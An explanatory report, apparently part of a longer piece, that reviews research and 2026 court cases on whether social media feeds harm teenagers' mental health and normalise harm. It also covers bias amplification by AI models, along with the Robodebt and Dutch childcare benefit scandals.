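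In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen ran a project called Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. A filing by American school districts revealed the study in November 2025. The plaintiffs say Meta buried evidence of causation, and they quote an employee who told colleagues that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta says it ended the work because the method was flawed, and that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. A week is short, and participants' expectations are a real problem for the study. But the published trials have the same problem with expectations, and it is a reason to run a better study, which Meta partly did later in 2020.

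Very few trials involve minors. In a Danish trial of 89 families with 181 children, half the families cut leisure screen time to three hours a week for two weeks. Jesper Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024) found a moderate improvement in the children's emotional and social difficulties. These families cut back on games and television as well as social media, and the parents who rated the children knew which group they were in. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned minors to a ranked or chronological feed and then measured their mental health.

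Experiments on individuals also miss what happens when a whole school joins a platform. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) studied this by comparing American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, and the evidence suggested that this was because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. This is good evidence that a social network can do harm, but Facebook had no ranked feed for almost all of that period. Removing the ranking algorithm might therefore leave much of the harm in place.

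### What the correlational studies add

Most research on teenagers compares heavy users of social media with light ones. Luisa Fassi and colleagues (2024) pooled 143 such studies, covering about 1.1 million adolescents, and found a correlation of 0.08 between time on social media and symptoms such as anxiety and depression. If time and symptoms both followed bell curves, about 52.5 percent of the heavier-using half would have above-average symptoms, compared with 47.5 percent of the lighter half. A review by the US National Academies of Sciences found that the research did not support a claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population.

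Studies that follow the same children for years can show whether heavier social media use comes before poorer mental health or after it. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. A 2025 University of Manchester study of about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 found no evidence that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year. Both studies relied on children's own estimates of their use, and neither had access to their feeds.

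Meta's best-known internal finding relies on teenagers' own judgments of how Instagram affected them. Slides that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 stated that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls, but the figure covered only girls who already had body-image problems. Of these, 32 percent said Instagram made things worse, 22 percent said it helped, and 46 percent said it made no difference. Meta pointed out that on the other 11 problems in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both results are weak evidence of cause, because few people can tell how they would have felt without an app they use every day.

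### How a feed can count as a defective product

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for their users' posts, so the plaintiffs sue over the company's own design choices, such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and weak age checks. They compare these features to a missing guard on a power saw, which makes the saw dangerous whatever it cuts.

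Judges have accepted this only in part. In 2023 the judge overseeing the Los Angeles cases rejected strict product liability claims, under which a maker can be liable for a defect even if it took care. She allowed negligence claims, which require a failure to take reasonable care. A federal judge in Oakland let product claims over some features proceed but held that Section 230 protected the use of algorithms to promote engagement. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that an appeals court declined to hear Meta's challenge at that stage, days before the states' trial in August 2026. The court reasoned that Section 230 can be a defence against liability but does not prevent a lawsuit.

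The effect of a design feature can be tested separately from content, because a company can show the same posts with and without autoplay and measure the difference. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, argued after the first verdicts that design can't be separated from content, because nobody would get hooked on an endless feed of drying paint. He is right that features need appealing posts to work, but a company can still measure how much a feature adds.

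### The verdicts of March 2026

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial was a 20-year-old woman who said that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that the apps had worsened her depression and body image. Meta blamed a turbulent home life, and YouTube said it was more like television than social media. On 25 March the jury found both companies liable (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)) and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. In June the trial judge refused to order a new trial, according to Sunil's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)), and NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube did too. No decision on the appeals appears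 to have come by early December.

The day before, a New Mexico jury had imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta in a consumer protection case. It found that Meta had knowingly harmed young users' mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay a further $567 million, including $420 million to treat young people, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M*. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution.

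The New Mexico judge who ordered new child safeguards for Meta did not restrict its recommendations, autoplay or infinite scroll. He reasoned that rivals use them too, so restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage (ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026)). The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), a local site relaying CNBC, adds that he thought an order to change the algorithm could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Meta said it would appeal.

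### The states' trial and its settlement

Four states opened a trial against Meta in Oakland on 18 August, the first test of claims by 29 states. Their lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class (Law360's *'Profits Won'*). The jury was advisory, so its verdict would not have bound the judge.

On 26 August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026) that Meta owes about $5 billion of this only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

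An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may therefore never learn whether the changes worked.

Other cases have also ended before a verdict. More than 1,600 school districts filed complaints against social media companies in 2026. The first due for trial, from Breathitt County, Kentucky, settled in May. Boninger (2026) objects in *Taken for a Googley Ride* that the district's deal with Google entrenches the company's products in its schools and releases Google from responsibility for future harm. Meta settled with the two plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial before it began (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*). Snap followed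 on 2 November, during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

### California's addictive-feeds law

California's law SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors a feed built from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, argued that choosing what to show is a form of speech and asked a federal court to suspend the law while their case continued.

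On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block California's addictive-feeds law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, he accepted that removing posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement, but called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. In his example, a platform recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because the platform's directors think cats are good.

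It is doubtful that feeds simply mirror users' preferences. Engineers choose how much a reply counts compared with a like, and Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking picked political tweets that users liked less than those in a chronological feed. Still, a company can choose weights to hold attention without meaning to say anything, and the constitutional question is whether the ranking expresses a message. Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win on that point. He did not find that feeds are addictive. Later in August he again refused to pause the California law (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*), and the companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. California filed its arguments there in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

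| | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states | California's SB 976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for under-18s | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day by default | 1 hour a day on the default feed |
| Personalised feed | No change | Teenagers may switch to a chronological feed | Off unless a parent consents |
| Companies covered | Meta | Meta | All platforms with such feeds |

ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports the settlement's two-hour default limit. TikTok's average test user spent about 108 minutes a day on TikTok. A teenager who spent that long on Instagram would reach neither of Meta's limits.

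### What a jury finding establishes

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in one woman's harm. A substantial factor must contribute more than trivially but need not be the only cause. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree. The judge told them not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts, so the verdict concerns the design's effect on her and doesn't settle whether harmful material reached her. It covers the design as a whole and doesn't single out the ranking.

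Sceptics such as the psychologists Candice Odgers and Christopher Ferguson have long argued that the research doesn't show that social media causes mental illness in teenagers. Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who think the harm is large, reply that he mixed breaks from social media of a few days, when people may feel withdrawal, with longer ones that did help. Critics of the verdicts say jurors decided a question that scientists have not settled.

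That criticism is fair if people read the verdict as a finding about teenagers in general, but an individual case is about whether the app harmed the plaintiff. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers would be depressed without an app and 120 are depressed with it. The app has harmed 20 people, which is a serious effect, but the chance that it caused the depression of any one of the 120 is only one in six. A plaintiff would need evidence from her own life, such as medical records and the timing of her symptoms, to persuade a jury that she was probably among the 20. If the app also prevented depression in 20 other teenagers, a perfect study would find an average effect of zero, but her claim could still be true.

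The New Mexico penalties depend even less on the size of the average effect, because a company can mislead parents about a risk that affects few children. Biedscheid made a broader claim when he called Meta's platforms a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis. That claim concerns the state's young people as a whole, and existing trials, which have mostly tested adults for a few weeks, give it only modest support.

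## Whether these systems make harm seem normal

Some critics fear that scoring systems and feeds gradually normalise harm, so that people see a harmful outcome as common, acceptable or unremarkable. People rarely sue over an outcome that seems normal to them. The term "normalisation" covers three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
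| People misjudge what others do or approve of | Guesses about other people, checked against what those people really do and think, under different feeds | Mixed: an engagement feed made a network seem more hostile to opponents, but made toxic posts seem less acceptable |
| People's own judgement shifts | Judgements made without the system's help, before and after exposure, with a control group | Moderate for absorbing a system's errors, weak for coming to accept harm |
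| Institutions treat wrongful outcomes as routine | Records of who knew and what they did, and a comparison with similar institutions that had no such system | Strong that it happened in two scandals, weak that algorithms caused it |

Social psychologists distinguish a descriptive norm, which is what people commonly do, from a prescriptive norm, which is what they approve of. An office worker may know that most of her colleagues swear in meetings and also that most of them disapprove of it. A feed could distort a person's belief about either norm without changing their belief about the other.

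### Three feeds on Bluesky

The most direct test of whether feeds distort these beliefs took place on the open network Bluesky. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 active American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each had one of three feeds, assigned at random:

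- a chronological feed
- an engagement-based feed
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which started from the engagement ranking but, among political posts, demoted toxic ones and those by people who post very often, and promoted constructive ones.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement feed showed people roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed did before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, puts the post-election increase in political posts at 57.3 percent, so the 80 percent figure probably applies only to outrage.

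Every week, participants estimated how much of Bluesky's content was toxic and how much was political. They also rated how appropriate they thought other users found it to post such content, and how appropriate they found it themselves, from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate). The table shows how much the answers differed between people with the engagement feed and people with the chronological feed.

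| Belief | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Share of content that is toxic | 3.75 points lower | 1.28 points lower (not significant) |
| How appropriate others find toxic posts | 5.19 points lower | 4.78 points lower |
| How appropriate the user finds toxic posts | 4.15 points lower | 4.05 points lower |

These results are evidence against normalisation. People whose feed contained more toxic posts thought such posts were, if anything, rarer. They also disapproved of toxic posts more, and thought that others did too. Northwestern's press release quotes William Brady, who led the study, as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But the figures in the paper's supplement show that these users overestimated their network's disapproval, and Kellogg Insight reports the same.

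Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often appear with angry replies, so users may reasonably conclude that others disapprove of such posts. The experiment did not test this, but results from the diversified feed give it some support. People with that feed saw fewer toxic posts than people with the engagement feed, yet before the election they rated such posts as more acceptable, by 3.93 points for their own view and 3.42 for their guess about others' views. Reducing the number of toxic posts in a feed may slightly weaken the norm against them if it also removes the public disapproval.

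The findings on hostility between the parties fit the critics' theory better. Users with the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other side, especially after the election. The feed therefore made users' networks seem both more partisan and less tolerant of abuse, and people who saw a lot of political fighting could easily have believed both.

All of these effects are small compared with an error that people made whichever feed they had. Before the election, users with the chronological feed overestimated the share of Bluesky posts that were toxic by about 33 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from the measurement, because software classified the posts, and people may consider many posts toxic that it doesn't flag. But the engagement feed can't have caused the error, since people without it overestimated by slightly more than people with it.

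The feeds did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. This result is imprecise because hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or moralised posts. For most kinds of content, the data could rule out only very large changes, roughly a doubling or a fall by more than half. People's views on six political issues, including abortion and gun control, did not become more extreme either, and those estimates are much more precise, generally to within a point on a 100-point scale.

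### What the reviewers questioned

*Nature* accepted the study before the researchers had any results and later published the reviewers' comments. Accepting a study in advance makes it harder to suppress an unwelcome finding, which is one reason to take the surprising result seriously.

In the paper's peer review file, one reviewer worried that participants might give the survey answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers responded by not telling participants how their feeds worked. The worry also seems less serious for a result that contradicted the researchers' prediction.

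Dropout is a bigger concern. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who missed more than a quarter of the weekly surveys. To keep more people, they lowered the requirement to five of the eight surveys, with the editor's approval. They still excluded 359 people for missing surveys and 166 for inactivity. More people dropped out with the chronological feed than with the others, though the difference could have been due to chance. The conclusions held when the researchers relaxed the rules further.

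Another reviewer objected that the researchers had not adjusted their main tests for the number of comparisons. The supplement compares the two feeds on seven beliefs in two periods, so about one of the 14 results could easily look significant by chance. After a strict correction, the pre-election fall in how acceptable users thought others found toxic posts would still be significant, but the fall in users' own approval would not. The fall in users' own approval is therefore better treated as a lack of support for normalisation than as proof of the reverse.

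A reviewer of the original plan raised a more basic problem. A feed may change what people approve of as well as what they think others approve of, and a misperception is the gap between the two. In this study, the engagement feed lowered users' own approval by about four points and their estimate of others' approval by about five. If everybody on Bluesky had used that feed, real and perceived approval would have fallen by almost the same amount, so people's guesses about one another would have stayed nearly as accurate as before.

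The results may not carry over to other platforms, since Bluesky's users lean left and had mostly chosen an unusual, fairly new network.

### Outrage that looks stronger than it is

Brady's earlier work gave him good reason to expect the opposite result. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used software to find people who had just tweeted about a political controversy. They messaged these people within 15 minutes and asked how outraged they had felt while writing, from 1 to 7. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had been. In three studies, the readers guessed about 0.6 points too high. They did not overestimate happiness. Readers who used social media most to follow politics overestimated outrage the most.

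The researchers then built two simulated feeds from these tweets. The people who wrote the tweets in each feed had reported similar levels of outrage, but readers had greatly overestimated it in one feed and judged it fairly accurately in the other. People who saw the overestimated feed rated the whole network's outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for the other feed. They also thought the network's members felt much colder towards the opposing party (16 degrees out of 100, against 48), and they judged new outraged tweets 0.43 standard deviations more appropriate for that network.

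This is evidence that a feed can shift a prescriptive norm in the direction critics fear. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because readers had already judged one set of tweets to be much angrier, so participants in effect compared an angry-looking feed with a calmer one. The people who wrote the tweets may also have played down their anger when a university asked about it. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found duplicated observations in the original data, corrected them and got the same results. This confirms the calculations, but the check used no new participants.

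The simulated feeds and the Bluesky experiment gave conflicting results on whether angry content makes anger seem acceptable. At least two differences could explain this. The simulated feeds tested outrage while the Bluesky experiment tested toxicity, and a tweet can condemn a politician without insulting anybody. The simulated feeds also showed tweets without their replies, so participants could not see anyone object. The Bluesky result is stronger evidence about real feeds because people used theirs for weeks, but it covers only toxic posts. A real feed could still make outrage without insults seem more acceptable.

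There is also evidence that people learn to express outrage from the response it gets. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, researchers analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and found that those who received more likes and retweets for outrage expressed more of it later. The same thing happened in simulated Twitter environments, where the researchers controlled the rewards. However, this finding is about behaviour, and people can learn that outrage gets approval without coming to believe that it is right.

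### Learning a machine's bias

A person's own judgement has shifted only if the change lasts after the advice stops. Automation bias is different, because someone who accepts a machine's wrong suggestion may still judge well without it. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, separated the two effects by asking people to answer before they saw the machine's answer.

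In their main experiment, fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it classified 65 percent of new groups as sad. New participants then did the task alone, and again with the model's answer shown after each of their own.

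| | Answered "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First participants | 53% |
| Model trained on their answers | 65% |
| New participants, working alone | 50% |
| The same people, first block with the model | 51% |
| The same people, last block with the model | 61% |

The model exaggerated the bias because its training answers were inconsistent. If most answers look random but slightly more than half are "sad", a model can raise its score by favouring "sad" in unclear cases. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained a model on completely random answers, 53 percent of them "sad", and it answered "sad" every time.

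When participants saw other people's answers instead of the model's, they picked up no measurable bias. This was partly because the human answers were less biased and partly because people defer more to a machine than to another person. Participants changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the model and 11 percent of disagreements with a person. When the researchers falsely described human answers as coming from an AI, the figure rose from 11 to 32 percent.

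In another experiment, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One program overstated the share by 25 points on average, and people who worked with it came to overstate it by about two points more than before. A program that was always right reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. People may therefore not notice when they pick up a bias.

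Glickman and Sharot also tested a bias with social consequences. They asked Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, for photographs of financial managers, and 85 percent showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants more often chose a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change.

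Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio had found something similar with image search in 2022. They searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main languages of dozens of countries, and the results showed more men for countries with greater gender inequality. They then showed 395 people pictures of workers in obscure trades, such as perukers (wigmakers). One group saw about nine men for every woman, as in the search results for some unequal countries, and another saw equal numbers. People who saw mostly men were more likely to picture the typical worker as a man and to favour a man for the job.

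Other researchers have found similar effects. Matthew Kay and colleagues (2015) found that skewed search results slightly shifted people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues (2024) had people search for occupations online, and those who looked at images afterwards showed stronger gender associations than those who read text. Some of the effect was still detectable three days later.

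These experiments give fairly good evidence that people absorb a system's errors. They give much weaker evidence about normalisation, because believing that most financial managers are men is different from believing that they should be. Judgements about dots and faces are even further from moral judgements. The experiments also show that accurate or balanced output improves people's judgement, so a well-designed system could reduce a prejudice in the same way. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's study, people at first assumed that the obscure trades were mostly male, and the balanced pictures corrected that assumption.

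### Whether people mind less

In eight studies by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023), people read about a company whose hiring process discriminated against women. Some read that a person had made the decisions, and others that an algorithm had. Participants were less outraged when the algorithm discriminated, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. In experiments in China, Liying Xu and colleagues (2022) found that people also had less desire to punish discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

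It is partly reasonable for people to be less angry when an algorithm discriminates, since people usually blame someone more for intentional harm. It becomes a problem when they are also less angry at the company, which chose the algorithm and could have tested it. A woman loses the same job whether an algorithm or a person unfairly rejects her. The experiments suggest that people react less angrily at first to discrimination by an algorithm. But they used short written scenarios and compared reactions at one moment, so they did not test whether people grow more tolerant after years of hearing about such cases.

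Some evidence suggests the opposite. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made worse ones. Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2023) found that one government algorithm's failure made people more suspicious of other government algorithms, while one official's failure had less effect on how they saw other officials. People may therefore be less angry at an algorithm but also less willing to trust it again. Publicity about a faulty score could make the public more alert to later ones.

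Wiktor Soral and colleagues (2018) surveyed adults and teenagers in Poland and found that those who encountered hate speech more often were less disturbed by it and more prejudiced against its targets. The surveys can't show that exposure caused these differences, because prejudiced people may spend time where hate speech is common. But the researchers also ran an experiment in which people who read many derogatory comments became less sensitive to such language than a control group. This is direct evidence that exposure desensitises people, at least in the short term.

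In the experiment where a browser extension hid toxic posts for six weeks, participants' own posts became less toxic, which fits this result. The Bluesky experiment does not fit it, because users who saw more toxic posts did not approve of them more, and may have approved of them less. One possible reason is that participants in Soral's experiment saw hate speech without any objections to it, while much of the abuse on Bluesky appeared alongside objections. If so, whether exposure dulls people's reactions could depend on whether a feed also shows the objections. The experiments on political attitudes can't settle this, because they mostly measured how people felt about the parties, not what conduct they found acceptable.

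### How Robodebt kept going

Institutions can also come to treat harm as routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. NASA's staff had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but gradually came to regard it as an acceptable risk because those flights had returned safely. To find a similar process in a welfare office, researchers need its internal records, which usually become available only after a scandal.

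Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. A computer compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If a recipient did not supply payslips to explain a discrepancy, the computer averaged the annual income over 26 fortnights and used that average to calculate a debt. MiDAS made the same mistake in Michigan. The Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

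Staff had sometimes used averaging before, but usually after trying to get the real figures from the person or their employer. Robodebt removed most of that work and moved the burden of proof to the recipient, who might need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 on the warnings officials had received.

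| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, sent senior managers examples of false debts | The scheme continued |
| 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt | The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the point, and it kept averaging |
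| 2018 | An outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful | Officials never asked for a final version |
| 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said the same | The government stopped using averages alone |

The commission attributed this record mostly to money and politics. The government had counted the expected savings in its budget and could not achieve them without averaging. Ministers wanted to look tough on welfare fraud, and senior officials were reluctant to tell them that the scheme might be illegal. The commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding.

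Parts of the record suggest that the harm came to seem normal. When newspapers began reporting false debts in early 2017, officials and ministers insisted that the department was doing what it had always done. They treated complaints as a public relations problem, and large numbers of calls from distressed people became routine. The commission thought it was apparent by then that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal.

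Other parts look more like concealment. An official who leaves legal advice in draft because the final version would be awkward does not see the practice as normal. The commission also found that the departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman's 2017 report did not resolve whether averaging was legal, but officials later cited it to defend the scheme. Other staff could then believe in good faith that somebody had checked. In this way, concealment by a few people may have made the scheme seem normal to everyone else.

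### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the harsh practice was an openly accepted reading of the law. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If a parent had received €10,000 in a year but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share, the authority could reclaim all of it. It also refused normal repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, and many lost their homes or jobs.

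From 2013, an algorithm helped choose whom to check by giving each application a risk score. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores without knowing what had raised them. The inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. But many families came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies instead. A fraud team stopped payments to all of an agency's customers together, whether or not there was evidence against each of them.

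In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had wronged a group of these parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped, and he also called for compensation. The first compensation payments came more than two years later.

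*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, traces the severe treatment of parents partly to 2013, when a television report about gangs claiming Dutch benefits in the names of Bulgarians led parliament to demand tougher action. The government also expected the fraud team to recover enough to cover its costs, which gave the team a reason to doubt parents' explanations. Officials who thought the repayments too harsh were told that the law required them. The highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could have reclaimed smaller amounts all along.

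This case fits the idea of normalisation better than Robodebt does, because so many people openly accepted the outcome. Judges approved the repayments in published rulings, and members of parliament had voted for the law. A parent who complained to the tax authority and then went to court could be told by both that the demand that ruined her was correct. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that it could happen again.

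### What the inquiries cannot isolate

Both inquiries relied on emails, memos and testimony, which are strong evidence of who knew what but can't show what would have happened without automation. The Dutch court's reading of the law would have ruined a parent whether a model or a clerk had selected her file. In Australia, staff could have averaged incomes with a calculator, though probably for far fewer people. Automation plausibly made the harm larger and removed staff who might have objected, but the inquiries cannot quantify either effect.

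Institutions also ignore warnings when no algorithm is involved. In Britain's Windrush scandal, the Home Office wrongly treated people who had lived in the country legally for decades as illegal immigrants, and some lost jobs, medical care or their right to return home. Caseworkers made those decisions under strict rules on documents. An official review in 2020 concluded that the harm was foreseeable and that the Home Office had missed repeated warnings.

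Inquiries are also a biased sample, because governments set them up when something has gone badly wrong for years. Cases where an institution responded to early signs of trouble get less attention. HMRC changed its travel checks within weeks of the first complaints about child benefit, and Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after one disappointing pilot. Both had the Dutch affair or Robodebt as a warning, so a notorious failure may make later officials harder to reassure.

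A better test would compare how long agencies take to correct similar errors in automated and manual decisions. Researchers could also give officials identical complaint files, tell some that a model had made the decision and others that a colleague had, and count how many in each group reopen the case. Bigman's results suggest that officials would see less wrongdoing in the model's decision, but Dietvorst's suggest that they would be quicker to distrust it.
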